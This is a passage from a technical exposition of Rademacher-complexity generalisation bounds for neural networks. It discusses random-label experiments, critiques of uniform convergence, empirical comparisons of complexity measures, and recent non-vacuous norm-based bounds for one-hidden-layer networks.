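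P( S_j ≥ R^(F_j) + s ) ≤ exp( −ns²/(8c²) )

By the union bound, the largest of the S_j exceeds the largest of the R^(F_j) by s or more with probability at most m·exp(−ns²/(8c²)). To turn this into a bound on the mean, we integrate the probability over s. Up to t = c·√(8·log m/n), where the union bound equals 1, we simply bound the probability by 1, which contributes t. Beyond t the probability falls so quickly that the rest of the integral is at most t/(2·log m). Therefore

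R^(F₁ ∪ … ∪ F_m) ≤ max over j of R^(F_j) + c · √( 8·log m / n ) · ( 1 + 1/(2·log m) )

The constant is larger than before, but c can be much smaller. The concentration inequality comes from Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2014), in *An Inequality with Applications to Structured Sparsity and Multitask Dictionary Learning*, who say that the rule "is certainly not new". For linear functions with weight vectors of length at most 1, the main term depends on the mean squared length of the inputs, while c² is their mean square along the direction where it is largest. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Maurer and colleagues found that c² was about 95% of the mean squared length for raw pixels, but less than 10% after subtracting the average image. Centring the data therefore makes the logarithmic term about three times smaller relative to the main term.

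When the trained function lies in one of the m classes, dividing delta among them gives a tighter bound than applying the rule for unions to the loss classes. Suppose we choose among 1,000 architectures, each with a loss in [0, 1]. Dividing delta equally among them raises the confidence term from 1.2/√n to 2.2/√n. The rule for unions adds 3.7/√n to the bound on the gap, even after we subtract 1/2 from every loss to make c as small as possible.

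The rule for unions is more useful when the final function combines members of several classes. A weighted average of networks with different architectures may lie outside all the original classes, but it lies in the convex hull of their union, which has the same complexity as the union. Maurer and colleagues apply this to predictors that combine M kernels. Earlier bounds multiplied the whole complexity by √(log M), but theirs adds a separate term that is small when the data spread over many directions.

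The rule also helps when a proof splits one complicated class into simpler ones. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) studies programs that search for a formula to fit data. It treats each possible structure of the formula as a class whose members differ only in their numerical constants, so searching over structures adds the logarithmic term to the bound. Golowich and colleagues use the rule for deep networks in which one of the first r layers is close to rank 1. Since any of the r layers could be the one close to rank 1, the class is a union of r simpler ones.

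Lei and Xie use doubling steps in the same way. They need to divide each hidden unit's change in output by the distance its weight vector has moved from its starting value, so they group the possible weight vectors into shells, with distances between a and 2a, 2a and 4a, and so on. Within a shell the distance varies by a factor of at most 2, so dividing by the lower limit instead increases the result by at most that factor. Each combination of a unit, a shell and a sign is one class. For a network with 10,000 hidden units and one output, eight shells are enough, with a separate argument for units that have moved less than a. That makes 160,000 classes, but the square root of the logarithm of this number is only about 3.5.

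## What the bounds say about trained networks

We can compute a trained network's bound by measuring its norm after training. The bound is valid, but it may be above 1, or it may fail to separate networks that generalise well from networks that don't. Experiments since 2016 have shown both problems many times. Researchers disagree about how much these problems come from particular norms and how much from uniform convergence itself.

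### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained again with the same architecture, optimiser and settings. The table gives their results without weight decay or data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). Random guessing is right 10% of the time.

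| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.8% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.7 million | 52.4% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger dataset, an Inception network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

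A class of ±1 classifiers that fits random labels perfectly has complexity 1. With ten categories we can argue through the loss class H, as for the memorising classifiers. We keep the true label wherever the random sign is −1 and substitute a wrong label wherever it is +1. A network that fits these altered labels has the losses that best match the signs, so we know that training has found the maximum over the class, which we normally couldn't be sure of. Zhang and colleagues also trained on data with only some of the labels corrupted, and the networks fitted the training set at every level of corruption. Hence R^(H) is about 1/2, the complexity term 2R^(H) is about 1, and the bound is vacuous.

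The experiment limits not only Rademacher bounds but any bound that depends only on the architecture, the inputs and the training settings, because such a bound has the same value for true and random labels. With random labels, the Inception network's gap is about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least about 0.9 for both sets of labels, although the gap with true labels is 14 points.

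*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) re-examines the argument using networks trained on random labels. If training effectively searched only a simple class, these networks would have a high training error. They don't, so the class is not simple, yet networks trained on the true labels generalise.

Zhang and colleagues show that a ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d coordinates. To construct one, we choose a direction in which all the inputs have different projections, and sort the examples by projection. We give hidden unit j a threshold just below the j-th projection, so that only the first j units are active on the j-th example. We can then set the output weights in order, each fitting one more example without changing the outputs on the earlier ones. For 50,000 images with 3,072 coordinates, this takes about 103,000 weights, and the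 smallest network in the table has more than ten times as many.

### How norm limits escape the argument

The results so far concern the class of all functions an architecture can compute. A class with limited norms may be unable to fit random labels, and then its complexity is small. For networks with one hidden layer, path norm at most B and inputs of length at most X, the complexity is at most 2BX/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Fitting typical random labels of ±1 with a margin of 1 would require a complexity of about 1, and therefore B of at least about √n/(2X). With 50,000 examples and X = 1, B must be at least about 112, so a network of path norm 5 can't fit such labels with that margin.

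A bound that uses the norm measured after training can therefore be small for a network trained on true labels and vacuous for one trained on random labels, as it should be. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this exception but doubted that the norm bounds of the time explained their results. Their regularisation experiments support this doubt, because they show that explicit penalties are not the main cause of the small generalisation gap. With weight decay switched on, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels, though the small AlexNet did not. Switching off both weight decay and data augmentation lowered Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 89.1% to 85.8%.

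So the reply works only if ordinary training on true labels happens to produce small norms.

### Norms that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured the norms for different sample sizes n. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimating each gradient from a single example. They stopped training each network once it classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10.

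The test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. But the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The spectral-norm bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and a similar bound by Neyshabur and others, therefore grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the test error by almost two thirds but multiplied the bounds by about 4.8 or more.

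Norm-based bounds replace the number of weights with quantities that turned out to grow with n. This is worse than a large constant, because even the crude bound that counts weights shrinks like 1/√n.

Nagarajan and Kolter found that choosing a larger margin γ did not remove the growth. Measuring distances from a better centre than the starting weights would not help either, because two networks trained from the same start on two independent samples also end up further apart as n grows. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the rate of 0.68 is specific to this experiment.

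### A construction where the smallest possible class fails

A smaller class might still give a useful bound. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore ask how tight a uniform bound could be if we chose the class with perfect knowledge of the algorithm and the distribution. They discard a fraction delta of all possible training samples, chosen to make the bound as tight as possible, and take F to be the smallest class that still works, which contains only the functions that the algorithm returns on the remaining samples. The bound must limit |L(f) − L^(f)| for every f in F on every remaining sample, including samples that the algorithm did not use to produce f.

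Their example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part s and a noise part t. For a label y of ±1, s = 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise t has D independent normal coordinates with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. The weights start at zero and take one gradient step of size 1 for each example, which gives

signal weights = 2n·u

noise weights = y₁t₁ + … + yₙtₙ

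Multiply the classifier's output by the true label, so that a positive number means a correct answer. Take D = 1,024n.

- On a new example, the signal contributes 4 and the noise a random amount of typical size 1. The error rate is about 0.003%.
- On a training example, the noise weights contain that example's own noise, which adds about 32. The result is about 36, so the training error is zero.
- Now reverse the noise of every training example and keep its signal and label. The result is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every one of these mirrored examples wrong.

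Normal noise is symmetric, so the mirrored sample S′ has the same distribution as the original sample S, and each is among the discarded samples with probability at most delta. The classifier trained on S is also very unlikely to have a high risk or to classify any point in S′ correctly. With delta at most 1/4, the probabilities of these four failures can be made to add up to less than 1, so by the union bound some S avoids all four. The classifier trained on that S belongs to F and has a risk near 0, but its empirical risk is 1 on S′, which the bound must cover. The uniform bound is therefore close to 1, although the classifier's actual gap is close to 0.

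The ordinary norm bound also fails here. The weight vector has length B of about 6√n, the inputs have length X of about 5.7, and the margin γ is about 36, so 2BX/(γ√n) is about 1.9 for every n.

Every function in F has a risk near zero, so the deviation is harmless: L^(f) exceeds L(f). A bound on L(f) − L^(f) alone would succeed, but 2R(H) must bound both directions. At delta = 0.05, the expected value of L^(f) − L(f) is about 0.95, so 2R(H) is at least that large. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their result would not apply to a truly one-sided bound. They add that there is no known easy way to make the existing tools one-sided, and show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one direction, fail in their examples.

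Nagarajan and Kolter also tested a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radius 1 for one class and 1.1 for the other. As the number of training examples n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly like 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label. This gives a sample from the same distribution, but the trained network misclassified every point in it. The evidence that uniform convergence fails here is experimental, since nobody derived the trained weights. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but distorted close to each training point.

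The conjecture is plausible, but two specially built distributions can't establish it for photographs or text. The result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

### Uniform convergence for a stand-in

In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a simple classifier that makes no errors. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, build their reply on such substitutes. Let q be a surrogate for the trained function f^. Then

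E[L(f^) − L^(f^)] = E[L(f^) − L(q)] + E[L(q) − L^(q)] + E[L^(q) − L^(f^)]

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term, over the class of possible surrogates. The other two terms need separate arguments. In the linear example, the surrogate's weights don't depend on the sample, so the middle term needs no uniform bound. The remaining quantity is the fraction of new examples on which the noise weights change the answer (0.003%), which we have to calculate directly.

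Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this modified classifier and objected that a bound for it doesn't fully explain the original. They are right, and the decomposition shows exactly which part the bound leaves unexplained.

Linear regression with more coordinates than examples is a more substantial case. Many weight vectors then fit the noisy answers exactly, with zero training error, and the method picks the shortest. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler showed in 2019 that, for certain input distributions, the risk of this solution approaches the noise variance σ², the lowest risk possible. Negrea and colleagues prove that if a fixed class contains the solution with probability above 2/3, its expected two-sided deviation cannot stay at or below 1.5σ² as n grows, so uniform convergence alone is useless here.

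The surrogate is the shortest exact fit to the answers without noise. The uniform deviation over its class shrinks to zero. The last term of the decomposition tends to σ² because the surrogate misses the noise that f^ fits. The first term is the increase in error from fitting the noise, and its bound comes from the 2019 analysis.

Most problems have no noise-free answers, so Negrea and colleagues also give a general method, which constructs a surrogate by forgetting part of the training data and averaging over what it might have been. They try it on a classifier of random bit strings that is right everywhere except on the exact opposites of its training examples. The classifier's error is 1 on a sample made of those opposites, which gives the usual failure. If the surrogate redraws 20 bits of every training string at random, the error on that sample falls to about one in a million, and the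 true risk doesn't change. For 1,000 strings of 100 bits, the resulting bound on the expected gap is below 0.03.

In this example we already know the risk, so the bound tells us nothing new about the classifier. The regression surrogate needs answers that nobody has. The reply shows that uniform convergence can be part of an explanation, but it doesn't give a number we can compute for a trained deep network.

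### Comparing measures across thousands of networks

A bound can be far too large and still be informative if it is larger for networks that generalise worse. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures for this property. They varied seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), with three choices for each, and trained the resulting 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to about the same training loss. Including repetitions and a second dataset, they trained over 10,000 networks.

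They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the right order by generalisation gap, −1 if it gets every pair wrong, and 0 for a measure unrelated to the gap. Because one influential setting can dominate this score, they also calculated it within groups of networks that differ in only one setting and averaged the results.

| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
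|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Frobenius distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral-norm bound ordered only about 23% of pairs of networks correctly by generalisation gap, so reversing its ordering would give better predictions. This is consistent with the theorem, because an upper bound and the quantity it bounds can move in opposite directions. For example, more dropout usually shrinks the gap, but in these networks it went along with larger norms, which increase the bound.

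The path norm ordered about 69% of pairs correctly. A measure based only on depth, with random guesses for networks of equal depth, would score almost as well over all pairs (0.36), but only 0.11 when one setting changes at a time. The path norm therefore captures more than depth, although it was nearly useless for changes in the learning rate (0.05).

An average can also hide cases where a measure fails completely. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue that a theory should hold under every change it claims to cover, so they judged each measure by its worst case. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction under at least one change of settings.

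This standard is strict, and the detailed results are more useful than the overall verdict. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, in contrast to what Nagarajan and Kolter saw with single-example batches. All the measures poorly predicted the effects of changing width and depth. Norm-based measures best predicted the effect of the learning rate.

Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why a norm can predict generalisation without causing it. Multiplying a linear classifier's weights by 10 doesn't change its error rate, but it does change a bound based on the norm of those weights. The norm is informative only because the training method set it in response to the data, so it may stop predicting generalisation if we change the method. *Position* (2025), which covers three architectures and two image datasets, argues that many of these measures are fragile.

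### Limits on any bound of this kind

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no formula using only the class, the training sample and the trained function can be accurate for all networks. If a class has VC dimension v and there are at most v/2 training examples, no such formula can estimate the true error of every training method to within less than about 1/8, even when some function in the class has zero true error.

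A simple case shows where the 1/8 comes from. Suppose there are v equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way, the sample contains at most half of them, and the trained function labels all of those correctly. If it also matches the true labels on the unseen inputs, its risk is 0. If the true labels there are set by fair coin tosses, its risk is about 1/4 or more. The sample and the trained function are the same in both cases, so the formula must give the same value for both, and that value is wrong by at least about 1/8 in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that failures of this kind affect at least 49% of combinations of method and distribution.

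A formula that also uses the training algorithm can estimate error more accurately. For example, it is easy to estimate the error of an algorithm that always returns the same function. But Gastpar and colleagues find a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how accurately its error can be estimated. Their main example uses parity functions, whose output depends on whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. If an algorithm learns a suitable part of this class, no formula can estimate its error to within 1/4 on all distributions.

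Whether these theorems cover Rademacher and path-norm bounds is open to debate. Gastpar and colleagues think they do, but acknowledge other views. Either way, the theorems rule out only a bound that is accurate everywhere. A bound could still be accurate for photographs and gradient descent and very loose elsewhere, provided that somebody identifies what is special about photographs. The theorems also don't rule out an accurate estimate of the error from a held-out test set, because it uses fresh data, but such an estimate doesn't explain the error.

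### A bound below 1 for a very wide network

For networks with one hidden layer, norm-based bounds have recently become much better. Lei and Xie measure the path norm from the starting weights. If w_j⁰ is the starting weight vector of unit j, and the network has one output, this norm is

|v₁||w₁ − w₁⁰| + … + |v_m||w_m − w_m⁰|

A unit whose weights barely change during training adds almost nothing to this norm, even if the weights themselves are large, so the norm need not grow with the network's width as the ordinary path norm does.

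Let P be the largest such norm in the class, let V be the largest allowed length of the vector of output weights, and let φ be a 1-Lipschitz activation. Then

R^(F) ≤ (V/n) · √( Σ over i and j of φ(w_j⁰·xᵢ)² ) + (P/n) · [ 4.24 · √( |x₁|² + … + |xₙ|² ) + c·s ]

Here s² is the sum of the squared components of the inputs along the direction where that sum is largest. The factor c grows only like √(log m), where m is the number of hidden units, from about 7.8 for 64 units to about 11.5 for 262,144.

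The proof splits the network's output into two parts. The first is what the network would compute if the hidden weights had stayed at their starting values. This part is a linear function of fixed features, so the calculation for linear classes gives the term with V. The second part is the change that training made to each unit's output, multiplied by that unit's output weight. Because φ is Lipschitz, the change is at most proportional to the distance the unit has moved. Dividing by this distance gives the path norm, and the union bound over shells of distances handles the division. The argument doesn't use the rescaling property of ReLU, so it also covers tanh.

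Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks with one output. Let A limit the root of the summed squared distances that the hidden units may move, so that the largest path norm in the class is P = AV, and let r be the length of the shortest starting vector. If A is at least r, then

R^(F) ≥ V·(A − r)/(4√2·n) · √( |x₁|² + … + |xₙ|² ) + V/(2√2·n) · √( Σ over i and j of φ(w_j⁰·xᵢ)² )

The proof compares a single unit with a linear function, as in the lower bound for deep networks. When A is well above r, the two bounds differ by a constant factor and at most a further factor of √(log m). The paper's abstract gives the gap as constant, while its text gives it as logarithmic. The logarithm matters only if the inputs concentrate along one direction, since otherwise s is small. The constant factor of 4.24 in the upper bound is 24 times its counterpart in the lower bound.

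The experiments tested the bound on two binary classification tasks, telling the digit 1 from the digit 7 in MNIST (13,007 training images) and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 (10,000 training images). The ReLU networks were trained with SGD on images scaled to length 1. Their widths ranged from 64 to 262,144 for MNIST and up to 131,072 for CIFAR-10. The widest network had about 268 million weights, more than 20,000 for every training example. Each experiment used five random seeds.

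With all constants included, their bound stayed below 1 in every setting and changed little with the width. None of the earlier bounds they compared, including those based on the ordinary path norm, spectral norms and the number of weights, stayed below 1 throughout. The term with 4.24 alone adds 8.5·P/√n to the bound on the gap, so with 13,007 examples P, the norm from initialisation, must have been below about 13 even in the widest network, which means that training had moved these networks very little as measured by this norm.

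This bound is below 1, which is progress against the complaint that norm bounds are always vacuous, but a bound below 1 can still be weak. Guessing between two equally common categories gives an error rate of 0.5. The bound also limits only the gap between the margin loss on the training images and the error rate on new images, so a guarantee about new images must add the training margin loss. Testing on 1,000 held-out images would give the error rate to within 0.04, at 95% confidence.

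Training also stopped once the training error was below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the digits or 50 through the vehicles. Nagarajan and Kolter instead trained until 99% of examples had a margin of 10, and under those conditions distances from the start grew with n. The experiments by Lei and Xie vary the width, not the sample size or the length of training, so they don't settle whether the new norm avoids this growth.

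The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer. It allows several outputs, but the experiments used only one, and a thousand categories would multiply the term with V by about 32. No comparable result exists for deep networks, and Ledent and colleagues describe the norm-based bounds for those networks as largely vacuous, by large margins. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about the large models now in use, which have many layers and choose among many thousands of outputs.

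### Altered networks and algorithm-dependent classes

Other methods reached non-vacuous bounds earlier, usually by changing the network. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network that draws its weights at random from a distribution around the trained values. In place of Rademacher complexity, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and one fixed before training. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples by adjusting the weight distribution to minimise the bound.

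Compression bounds depend on the number of bits needed to describe a network, like the binary-code bound for structural risk minimisation. They can be small if the trained network still works after we remove most of its weights or round them coarsely. Ledent and colleagues cite several non-vacuous results of both kinds for practical architectures, including some that use part of the data to choose the reference distribution. They also cite a PAC-Bayes bound for networks with one hidden layer that depends on Frobenius norms but not on the width. Versions of this bound for the network without added randomness depend on the width again.

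In these cases, the guarantee applies to the randomised or compressed network. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that altering the network may make the bounds work by removing the small distortions around the training points. The altered network then serves as the surrogate, with the advantage that we can build it and use it instead of the original.

Another approach is to define complexity through the algorithm. The class then has to depend on the actual sample as well, because the linear example shows that restricting a fixed class to the functions an algorithm is likely to return isn't enough. With a sample-dependent class, swapping points with a ghost sample needs a new justification. Rana, Das and colleagues credit Sachs and others with generalisation bounds for such classes in 2023 (*Learning in the Right Directions*, 2026).

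Rana and colleagues apply Rademacher complexity to a single training step. Their class contains the updates an optimiser such as SGD or Adam could make from its current state, and the complexity measures how strongly random variation between examples can affect the gradient along those updates. Symmetrisation then bounds the error of the estimated gradient along every possible update at once, including the one the optimiser picks using the same batch. With an assumption about the curvature of the loss, this bound guarantees a minimum decrease in the risk.

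Estimates of Rademacher complexity were used to choose between SGD and Adam updates while fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.3-70B. After 100 updates, the loss was lower than with either optimiser alone. The theory assumes a fresh batch at a fixed state, so it bounds the error of a single step but not the generalisation gap of the finished model.
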